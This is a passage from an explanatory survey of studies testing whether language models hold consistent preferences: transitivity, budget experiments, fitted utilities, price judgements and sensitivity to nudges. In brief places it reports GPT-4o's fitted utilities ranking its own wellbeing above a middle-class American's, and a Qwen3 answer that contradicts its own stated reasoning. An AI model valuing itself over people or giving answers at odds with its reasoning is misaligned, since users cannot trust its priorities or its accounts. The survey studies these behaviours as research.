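That last step is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour may be so complicated that the shortest way to describe it is to describe the goals and biases that produce it. In that case, the realistic account would be about as simple as the three above, but Occam's razor would still give no reason to prefer the true account to its opposite. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right answer is short, but they would already need to know the answer to choose that language.

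Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must add what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. The Preference-Behavior Model contains several:

- Precision cannot be negative, which excludes the anti-rational agent.
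- The agent's habits are limited to repeating or avoiding its last action and to uniform lapses. This excludes an indifferent agent with a separate habit for every situation.
- The agent cares only about money, the payoff gap and the environment, and never prefers less money overall or more environmental damage for its own sake.
- The preference weights stay the same across all the scenarios of a game.

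These assumptions are sensible for short games with tokens, but the choices in the games could not have established them. Accurate prediction can't establish them either, because a rational agent would make the same choices in new scenarios as an agent with the opposite preferences that always chose what it liked least. The personas provide some outside evidence, since Abels and colleagues knew what each model had been told to value and the estimates mostly leaned in that direction. This supports the assumptions if the models were trying to follow their instructions, which is also an assumption about their planning. The control condition, where altruism seemed to vanish in the games, had no instruction to compare the estimates with.

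The limit on habits is the assumption most open to doubt for language models, because Foster's subjects strongly favoured whichever action came first. The Preference-Behavior Model has no parameter for such a habit, and each game and persona had only one wording. If a phrase or layout made a model more likely to keep its tokens, that effect could appear in the estimates as self-interest. Testing several wordings of each game would help separate the effect of wording from self-interest.

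Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his are better. Her action fits both explanations, but an observer who knew what the variables in her program meant could see which quantity she calculates and how she uses it. Researchers can already read the logits of an open-weight language model, but a high logit shows only that the model is likely to choose an option. The model could prefer that option, or it could have a habit of picking the first one on the list.

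## Do language models choose as if they had one ranking?

A single choice always fits some ranking, but no single ranking can produce certain combinations of choices. Researchers have looked for such combinations among paired choices and among purchases at different prices. They have also tested how well one list of utilities predicts a model's choices. Recent models do well on these tests when the choices are simple ones about money or the outcomes are very different. They do worse on moral comparisons, where swapping the order of two options often changes the ranking.

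### Cycles among noisy choices

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. Its answers can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles. An agent that tosses a coin each time will therefore produce a cycle in 25% of triples on average, while an agent that follows a ranking without error will never produce a cycle.

An agent can also have a single ranking but make mistakes when choosing. If it ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the higher-ranked option in each pair 80% of the time, its answers will form a cycle in 16% of triples (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 for one direction plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 for the other). Counting cycles would make this agent look inconsistent even though its ranking is transitive. Researchers therefore need a version of transitivity that applies to choice probabilities.

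The weak utility model is the most lenient version. It holds if there is a fixed ranking of the options such that, in every pair, the agent picks the higher-ranked one at least half the time. Equivalently, for any three options, if the agent picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must also pick A over C at least half the time. Any agent that follows the logit choice rule with positive precision satisfies this model.

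A mixture model instead explains variation by supposing that the agent draws a new ranking each time it chooses. If an agent draws the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. It violates the weak utility model, although every ranking it uses is transitive. Conversely, an agent that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, satisfies the weak utility model. No mixture fits this agent's choices, because every ranking with A over B and B over C also has A over C.

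Researchers usually have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of choices. An agent that picks A over C 55% of the time will still pick C more often in about a quarter of samples of 20 choices. Bayesian model selection allows for this by comparing how probable the observed choices are under the weak utility model with how probable they are under an unconstrained model, which permits any choice probabilities. The ratio of the first probability to the second is the Bayes factor, and values well above 1 favour the weak utility model.

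In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) applied this method to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models chose between gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people's choices. One set ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the prize falling by 25 cents each time the chance rose by 1/24. The study used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the odds and prizes, both orders of each pair and ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all.

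Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors (300 for the weak utility model and 300 for the mixture model) gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those were against the mixture model. All 11 came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

This result is weaker than it looks, because Song and colleagues combined the two orders of each pair before testing. A language model that always answered "Gamble 1" would appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time. This affects the Bayes factor. If every pattern of choice probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor is the share of patterns that satisfy a choice model given the data, divided by the share that satisfy it beforehand. For five options, the share beforehand is 12% for the weak utility model and 5% for the mixture model.

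If a language model chooses each option exactly half the time, the share of patterns that fit the weak utility model stays at 12%, so the Bayes factor for that model is 1, which is inconclusive. The share that fits the mixture model rises from 5% to about 95%, because nearly all patterns close to even choice fit a mixture, and the Bayes factor is roughly 19. The test would therefore treat the choices of a language model that ignored the gambles as strong evidence for transitive preferences. The mixture model consistently came out best for the versions without fine-tuning, but position bias or random choice would produce the same result. The weak utility model did better only for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

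### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested models on seven moral principles from a theory in psychology: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each principle had a one-sentence example of a violation, such as a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel or someone cheating strangers at cards. The models compared two violations at a time and chose the morally worse one. The study kept the results for the two orders of each pair separate.

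Wasson and colleagues took violations from a 2015 collection by Clifford and colleagues and grouped them into six sets of seven, from more to less severe, so each set had 21 pairs. They presented each set in both orders to five language models, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the language model's output, so they did not need repeated samples or Bayes factors. Besides the weak utility model and the mixture model, they tested a stricter condition, under which the language model must follow one ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair.

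| Model | One order, at least 50% | One order, at least 90% | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs, or 0.24%, follow a ranking, so chance cannot explain the 36 passes. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed the weak utility model, only one of the 35 possible triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce almost nine on average. So within a single layout, most of these models came close to having a ranking.

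However, swapping the positions of the two violations in each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, running over the squirrel went from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of presentation, but an agent that reverses its priorities in this way does not have one ranking that a principal could rely on.

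Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which concealed the problem. Four of the five models then satisfied both the weak utility model and the mixture model, and all four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 sets did. This can happen because opposite answers in the two orders average close to 50–50, and even choices always fit a mixture. The agreement about physical harm and disloyalty may partly reflect the examples, since human raters had judged the physical harms more severe in every set.

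All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method needs the probability of the first word or digit. The results may therefore understate how consistent the models are when they reason before answering.

### Purchases at different prices

Purchases can reveal more about preferences than choices between two options, because a shopper who buys one bundle of goods turns down every other bundle the same money could have bought. Suppose an agent buys two goods on two occasions, at prices of 1 and 2 the first time and 2 and 1 the second.

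| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On the first occasion, the agent could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over to spend on more of either good. If it prefers more to less, it must like (2, 4) better than (4, 2). The second purchase implies the opposite by the same reasoning, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

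The generalized axiom of revealed preference extends this to any number of purchases. Buying a bundle reveals that the agent considers it at least as good as any other it could afford. If a chain of such comparisons ranks bundle x at least as high as bundle y, the agent violates the axiom by buying y when x would have cost strictly less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this one condition is enough. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when all of them could result from maximising some utility function that has no jumps and always increases with more of each good. The function can also be concave, which means roughly that the agent does not favour extremes over mixtures. Purchases that satisfy the axiom therefore cannot be called inconsistent on any other grounds.

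The theorem also provides a way to check the data. It says that a suitable utility function exists if there are numbers u₁, u₂ and so on for the bundles, and positive numbers λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the budgets, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

In the example, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

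Shoppers often break the axiom slightly, so economists also measure the size of the violation. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index does this by shrinking the budgets used in the comparisons. At a level e, a purchased bundle counts as preferred to another only if the other bundle cost no more than e times the amount spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10, so the contradiction remains at every level above 0.8 and the index is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means the purchases are fully consistent.

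An index of 1 does not always mean that the agent's choices satisfied the axiom. If one of the rejected bundles had cost exactly 10, the full budget, even a tiny reduction in the budget would remove that comparison and break the contradiction. The index would be 1 even though the axiom failed. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, provided the agent spends its whole budget.

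### High scores and simple rules

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods in 25 tasks with different prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. In one variation, the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point. In another, the model chose from 11 listed bundles.

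| Average efficiency index | People | GPT-3.5, standard prompt | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people in all four kinds of task. Its scores fell sharply in both variations, and by more than theirs.

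A test like this is informative only if inconsistent agents are likely to fail it, so two budgets are too few. An agent that picked a random point on each budget line in the earlier example would pass eight times out of nine, because it contradicts itself only if both points fall in the third of the line that is also affordable under the other budget. With 25 budgets, 99.9% of Chen and colleagues' simulated random choosers broke the axiom, so random choice does not explain the high scores.

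An agent could satisfy the axiom perfectly by following a simple rule, such as spending half its budget on each good, whatever the goods are. Chen and colleagues also checked that GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its price rose, but an agent that always split its spending equally would pass that check too. GPT-3.5 seems to have followed a similar rule, since they estimated that it gave almost equal weight to the two goods in all four kinds of task. In one of these, the goods were its own payment and a stranger's, and people put about 74% of the weight on themselves.

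These weights and the estimated curvature of the model's utility describe an agent that divides its points roughly in proportion to how many units each point buys. If one point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, the agent spends about 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. A model could do this by arithmetic on the numbers in the prompt, without any view about food or money. The estimates alone cannot establish that it does, but this would also help explain why its scores fell when the prompt expressed prices the other way round.

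Later models have scored about as well on the standard task. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average indices of 1.000 for versions of GPT and DeepSeek, 0.980 for Qwen and 0.953 for Llama in choices about risk. In choices about sharing, the averages ranged from 0.968 to 0.999. Comparable experiments with people have produced averages of 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing.

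These experiments never examine longer chains of choices separately, because they used only two goods. With two goods, any cycle among three or more purchases already contains a contradiction between two of them. Andrews suggests using more goods and more budgets, which is inexpensive with a language model.

It is also unclear which choices should be consistent with one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent, whereas a language model can play many characters. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role within each batch of questions, and cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with the axiom.

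### Fitting one list of utilities

Budget experiments cover only what a model can buy. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to rank almost anything, so they wrote 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting Earth. They started with a random sample of the 124,750 possible pairs and fitted utilities to the model's answers. They then added pairs whose utilities were close or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They generally asked a model each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

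They fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model with Gaussian errors. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Suppose a horse has an average utility one unit above a kayak's. If both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the horse 84% of the time. If both are 2, it does so 69% of the time. In either case, the outcome with the higher average wins more than half the time, so the averages give a single ranking of all 500 outcomes.

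Mazeika and colleagues then tested how often the fitted utilities predicted a model's preferred option in pairs left out of the fitting. The models ranged from a Qwen with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with capability, which they measured by scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. More capable models also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, and for the largest models under 1% of triples contained a cycle. The more capable models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes.

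A cycle rate of 1% is far below the 25% that coin-tossing would give, but even a crude ranking can produce it. An agent could sort the 500 outcomes into five equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, and toss a coin only between outcomes in the same group. A cycle can then occur only if all three outcomes come from one group. This happens in about 1 in 25 triples, and a quarter of those will be cycles, so the overall rate is about 1%. Asteroid strikes and kayaks are easy to order, so a low cycle rate across such varied outcomes does not show that a model has a consistent ranking of, say, twenty similar flights.

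More capable models may also answer more consistently because they understand the outcomes better or are less likely to choose an option based on its position. Neither explanation requires a change in what the models value. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the utilities are more than a summary of the answers. Simple linear formulas could predict the utilities from a model's internal activations, with greater accuracy in larger models. The activations therefore contain information about the ranking, though the model may not use it. Andrews regards the strength of the trend as contested, because later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found substantial incoherence.

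### Indifference, gaps and forced answers

Like Song and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues had to decide how to handle position bias. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o always picks A when it is indifferent but has to choose. As evidence, they found that the fitted utilities predicted other choices much better when they treated such answers as ties.

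The car example would look the same if GPT-4o had a preferential gap. An experimenter could test for a gap by making a small improvement, such as raising the $3,000 to $3,050, but changes of thousands of dollars are too large to reveal one.

Studies of completeness have measured three different things. Buchanan and Foster use the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. Almost any model passes that test when the prompt demands a "1" or a "2". In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, every model assigned those two answers at least 98% of the probability on average. Mazeika and colleagues use the strength of a model's preferences, but an agent that is indifferent between many options can still have complete preferences. In a third approach, a model must choose the same option when the order of the options is reversed.

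*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) took that third approach, testing models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and the paper counted an answer that changed with the order of the options as a violation of completeness. The pattern that Mazeika and colleagues treat as indifference would therefore count as a violation in this test.

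Tak and colleagues tested transitivity by looking for cycles among triples of options. They tested continuity by offering a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10, raising the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checking that the model switched to the gamble only once. They tested independence by mixing the same third gamble into two others and checking whether the model's preference between the two stayed the same. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied these conditions more often than models that did not. This suggests that at least some inconsistency in quick answers comes from limited processing rather than conflicting preferences.

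However, the continuity and independence tests reveal little about a model's own preferences, because their prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. One independence question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, both with $10 otherwise. The first gamble is never worse, so the model only has to read the question and follow the instruction to answer correctly. The instruction also removes the reason for the choice people make in the Allais paradox, where they give up some expected money to be certain of a prize.

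### Consistent rankings can be bad or idle

An agent that passed all these tests could still have terrible priorities. As Andrews stresses, the axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not their content. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Making such a model more consistent would only make it apply those priorities more reliably.

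A ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared the answers with utilities they had fitted separately. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. That suggests the ranking carries over to a different kind of question, but naming a painting has no consequences for the model. A stronger test would use tasks the models have to perform.

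A model's answer can contradict the reasoning before it, as one of Tak and colleagues' transcripts shows. Qwen3 8B was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that it could not receive money and had no preferences, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30. A consistency test would record this as a preference for more money.

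## Do prices, wording and layout change the preferences a model states?

A ranking is enough to choose between two flights at the same fare. If the better flight costs $60 more, an agent also needs an estimate of whether the difference is worth $60 to the traveller. It can prompt a language model to estimate that amount from the traveller's instructions, as several systems for learning preferences do. The estimates are useful only if they are consistent with one another, and a model's answers can imply conflicting amounts even when they contain no preference cycles.

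### Asking for a price in two ways

To test whether the amounts agree, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models short descriptions of a user, such as "Keeping the trip short is my main priority". They then asked two kinds of question:

- An item query describes an item without a price and asks for the most the user would pay for it.
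- An offer-pair query describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. A positive answer means the second item could cost more, and a negative answer means it would have to cost less.

Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the dollar value of the item minus its price. Suppose the first offer is item x at price p, the second is item y at price q, and the answer to the offer-pair query is r. The user is indifferent when U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, so

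r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose a model answers item queries by valuing one ticket at $300 and another at $260, and the tickets cost $250 and $240. The first is worth $50 more than its price and the second $20 more, so the implied difference (second minus first) is −$30. If the model answers −$10 to the offer-pair query, the discrepancy is $20. Both amounts favour the first ticket, so a test that compares only rankings would miss the discrepancy. But if the airline cut the second fare by $20, the item values would still favour the first ticket by $10, while the direct answer, adjusted for the cut, would favour the second by $10.

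The self-consistency hypothesis is that one dollar value per item can reproduce the average answer to every question. The global test finds the best-fitting values and measures the typical error that remains (the root mean squared error). Even a consistent model would show some error, because its answers vary from call to call. Ford and colleagues therefore simulated a consistent model with the same variation 2,000 times, refitted the values each time, and counted how often the simulated error was at least as large as the real one.

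Two local tests are meant to find the source of any conflict. The item-value test compares a direct answer with the difference between two item values, as in the example. The path test compares a direct answer with the sum of the answers for smaller steps. If a model's answer is −$40 for moving from a five-hour flight to a six-hour one, and −$50 for moving from six hours to seven, its answer for moving from five to seven should be −$90.

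The items were 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms that differed only in star rating. Each type of item came with three descriptions of the user, making nine groups of questions per model. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The table shows the typical error in dollars and as a share of the average listed price, followed by the results of the item-value test in 48 comparisons.

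| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) | Item-value test failed | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 31 | 2 |
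| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 20 | 1 |

Five models failed the global test in all nine groups, and Qwen failed it in four. A crude formula for combining features such as travel time cannot explain the failures, because the fit gives each item its own value and assumes nothing about how features affect that value. Qwen's errors were among the largest, but its answers varied so much between calls that chance could account for more of them, so its fewer failures do not make it the most consistent model.

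The hotel errors are large partly because of the design. The flight fit had 19 adjustable values for 38 questions in each group, while the hotel fit had only three for 23 questions, so it could not match contradictory answers as closely. The hotel offers were also extreme, ranging from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000.

A reversal means that the two kinds of question favoured different offers by more than sampling error would explain. The six models produced 19 reversals in 288 comparisons, and 12 of the reversals involved flights. For Claude Opus 4.8, the two kinds of question favoured different tickets in five of 18 flight comparisons. Hotels produced only one reversal despite their larger errors, because a discrepancy changes the choice only when it exceeds the gap between the offers.

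Failure rates on the path test ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, but there were few reversals. Splitting a change into more steps tended to worsen the conflict. In a separate check on four paths, GPT-OSS's average discrepancy grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. An agent that adds up many small trade-offs may therefore reach a different total from one that asks about the whole change at once.

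### Inferring prices from choices

Another way to obtain an amount is to watch a model choose. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel and fitted a logit choice rule to the answers. Dividing the weight on a feature by the weight on price gives the model's willingness to pay for it. If a harbour view adds 0.5 to a room's utility and each extra HK$100 subtracts 0.1, for example, the view is worth HK$500. Reusens and colleagues compared the results with estimates from a 2015 study of hotel guests:

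| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$771 | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 |
| Hotel club access | HK$437 | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Refundable booking | HK$122 | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 |

These amounts were sensitive to layout. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the positions of the two rooms, the value of the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o. Gemini's estimate barely changed. Several smaller models chose the first room so often that the method gave no usable estimates for them.

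Descriptions had a large effect on all three models. Removing the prompt's explanation that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value the models placed on club access. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value Gemini placed on the view and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

Information about the user moved the amounts even further. After seeing three past choices of the more expensive room, the models valued club access at 6 to 10 times the original amount. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimate for club access reached HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The method divides by the weight the model gives to price, so figures like this arise when that weight is close to zero. They show that the model almost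 ignored price, and an agent should not read them as amounts anyone would pay.

### Defaults, suggestions and labels

Layout can also steer a choice when the options stay the same. A nudge is a change in presentation that makes people more likely to choose an option without removing the alternatives or greatly changing their cost. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested language models on a game that psychologists had designed for people.

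*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) covers fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families. In the study's game, the player sees a table of baskets and prizes. Each prize is worth a known number of points, but the number of each prize in each basket is hidden. Revealing one cell usually costs two points, and the player tries to pick the most valuable basket without spending too much on information.

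People accepted a default basket about 88% of the time, while several models accepted it 99% to 100% of the time. In another version, one prize was cheaper to check than the others. When it was a poor choice to check, people still checked it 57% of the time, and most models did so 83% to 100% of the time.

However, accepting the default is poor evidence of bad judgement on its own, because it was usually a good move. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, and it often scored well. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version with eight models, models earned 176 to 180 points when the default was offered and people earned 175. Without it, models earned 143 to 163 points and people earned 161.

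Random suggestions give stronger evidence. At the start of some rounds, the game recommended a random basket and revealed its largest cell for free. In the earlier version, people took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. People earned about the same with or without the suggestions. GPT-4o earned 171 points without them, matching people, but no model earned more than 159 points with them.

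Nudges also affect what agents buy on websites. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) sent 3,600 browser agents to a simulated grocery store to buy six products. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each product category had two options, and the experiment nudged half the agents towards each one, so if a nudge had no effect, 50% of agents would choose the target option. With reasoning turned off, agents chose a preselected product 92% of the time and one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction 96% of the time.

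The shopping instructions gave no preference between the products, so the agents had little reason to reject a preselected one, and a shopper might want the information in the satisfaction label. These results therefore don't show whether a nudge would override a user's explicit request. An experimenter could test this by attaching the label to a product that the user had asked to avoid.

### Described gambles and disguised games

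Psychologists have found that people may make different risky choices when they read the probabilities than when they see outcomes for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested a version of this with 20 language models and 360 people. It presented gambles either by stating the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, or by listing 20 or 100 past payoffs. The models read these payoffs without trying the gambles themselves.

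Ge and colleagues compared models' choices between gambles with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 came close, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. Their choices also changed far more than the reasoning models' did when a history of outcomes replaced the stated odds, when the gambles swapped places, or when the prompt asked for an explanation. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the difference between the two groups may be smaller in other tests. Matching the agent is also a stricter standard than consistency, since someone who dislikes risk can have consistent preferences and still turn down the higher average payoff.

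A cleaner test is to describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a certain gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the certain option leaves $1,500, and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Most people take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, so their choices don't fit any single ranking of the final amounts. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were more sensitive to gain and loss wording than people were, while reasoning models were largely unaffected.

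Social context can matter as much as the description of the odds. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models play a version of the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. One player offers another a share of a sum of money and keeps all of it if the other refuses, so the first player earns the most by offering nothing. Most models offered close to half.

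Cook and colleagues then disguised the same payoffs as a currency trade. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount and would receive the full market price if the buyer declined. Models generally kept more for themselves, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. In their written reasoning for the original game, the models often recalled academic research on fair offers, and they were less likely to do so in the trading version. Some of their apparent generosity may therefore have come from remembering a famous experiment.

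The model's role mattered too. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% when it advised the player dividing the money, but offered about 44% when the prompt told it to act as that player. How a model divides its own hypothetical money may therefore be a poor guide to how it would divide a principal's.

### What counts as a fault

Consistency requires the same answer only when nothing relevant has changed. A hotel club that serves breakfast and cocktails is worth more than one with no stated benefits, so some of the fall in willingness to pay was reasonable. A gamble's history also gives different information from its stated odds. A 70% chance of winning could easily produce 15 wins in 20 tries, and a player who saw only those results might estimate the chance at 75%. The audit by Ford and colleagues may also be affected. Its test treats an item's value as the same whether or not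 the model sees a price, but a listed price can suggest something about the item's quality.

The dictator game is harder to judge. A person can split money equally with a stranger without giving a bank a discount, so a model that does the same may have a consistent concern for fairness between people. Changing the model's role from adviser to player also changes whose money is at stake.

Other shifts are harder to defend. Swapping the positions of two hotel rooms gives an agent no new information about either one, and Kahneman and Tversky's two versions lead to the same final amounts. Cook and colleagues also had models search for a job with the stated aim of maximising lifetime income. Nearly all of them sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the unemployment benefit they were already receiving, a choice that no level of patience justifies.

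People make many of these mistakes too. Ford and colleagues note that framing affects how much people say they would pay, and suggest running their audit on people to see whether models are less consistent than people are. That comparison would show whether wording affects a purchase more when it is delegated to a model. It would not settle what an agent should do, since a traveller who dislikes being swayed by sales talk may want an agent that resists it.

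Errors in models also give sellers an opportunity, because a phrase that sways one popular model could influence purchases for everyone who uses it. Sellers may already be responding. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* reports measurable evidence that sellers are changing how they write online to influence AI agents.

### Remedies

More reasoning reduces some effects but not others. In the grocery experiment, high reasoning effort cut the choice of preselected products from 92% to 86% but raised the choice of products with the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. In the basket game, some recent reasoning models were about as sensitive to nudges as people, but only in certain configurations, and Dolan reports that they cost an estimated 30 to 100 times as much as a standard model. Ge and colleagues attribute the steadier choices of reasoning models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning,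 because versions of the same open model with and without it behaved differently. In the job search, however, the reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 accepted offers below the benefit more often than the ordinary version.

Changing the prompt helped less. Neither asking models to think step by step nor showing them examples of human play reliably reduced their response to nudges in the basket game. Bini and colleagues told older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to think of themselves as rational investors. This made the models' answers somewhat more rational, but adding useful information to the same instruction did not reduce their biases. Assigning personas barely changed most models' offers in the dictator game. The exception was Gemma 3, for which personas explained about two thirds of the variation in offers.

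Repeating a question reduces random variation, but it cannot remove a difference between the average answers to two kinds of question. Reusens and colleagues recommend randomising the order, checking for absurd trade-offs such as a preference for higher prices, and keeping a person involved in the decision. Ford and colleagues recommend auditing a model on the kind of items it will handle and checking its estimates against real people's judgements.

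An agent could also apply the audit to a single purchase by asking for item values and a direct comparison. With the tickets at $250 and $240, both methods favour the first, so the agent could buy it despite the $20 discrepancy. If the second fare fell to $220, the methods would disagree, and the agent would have a specific question to ask the traveller. This check would catch only conflicts between the two methods, since both could agree on an amount the traveller would reject.

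## Do models act on stated preferences?

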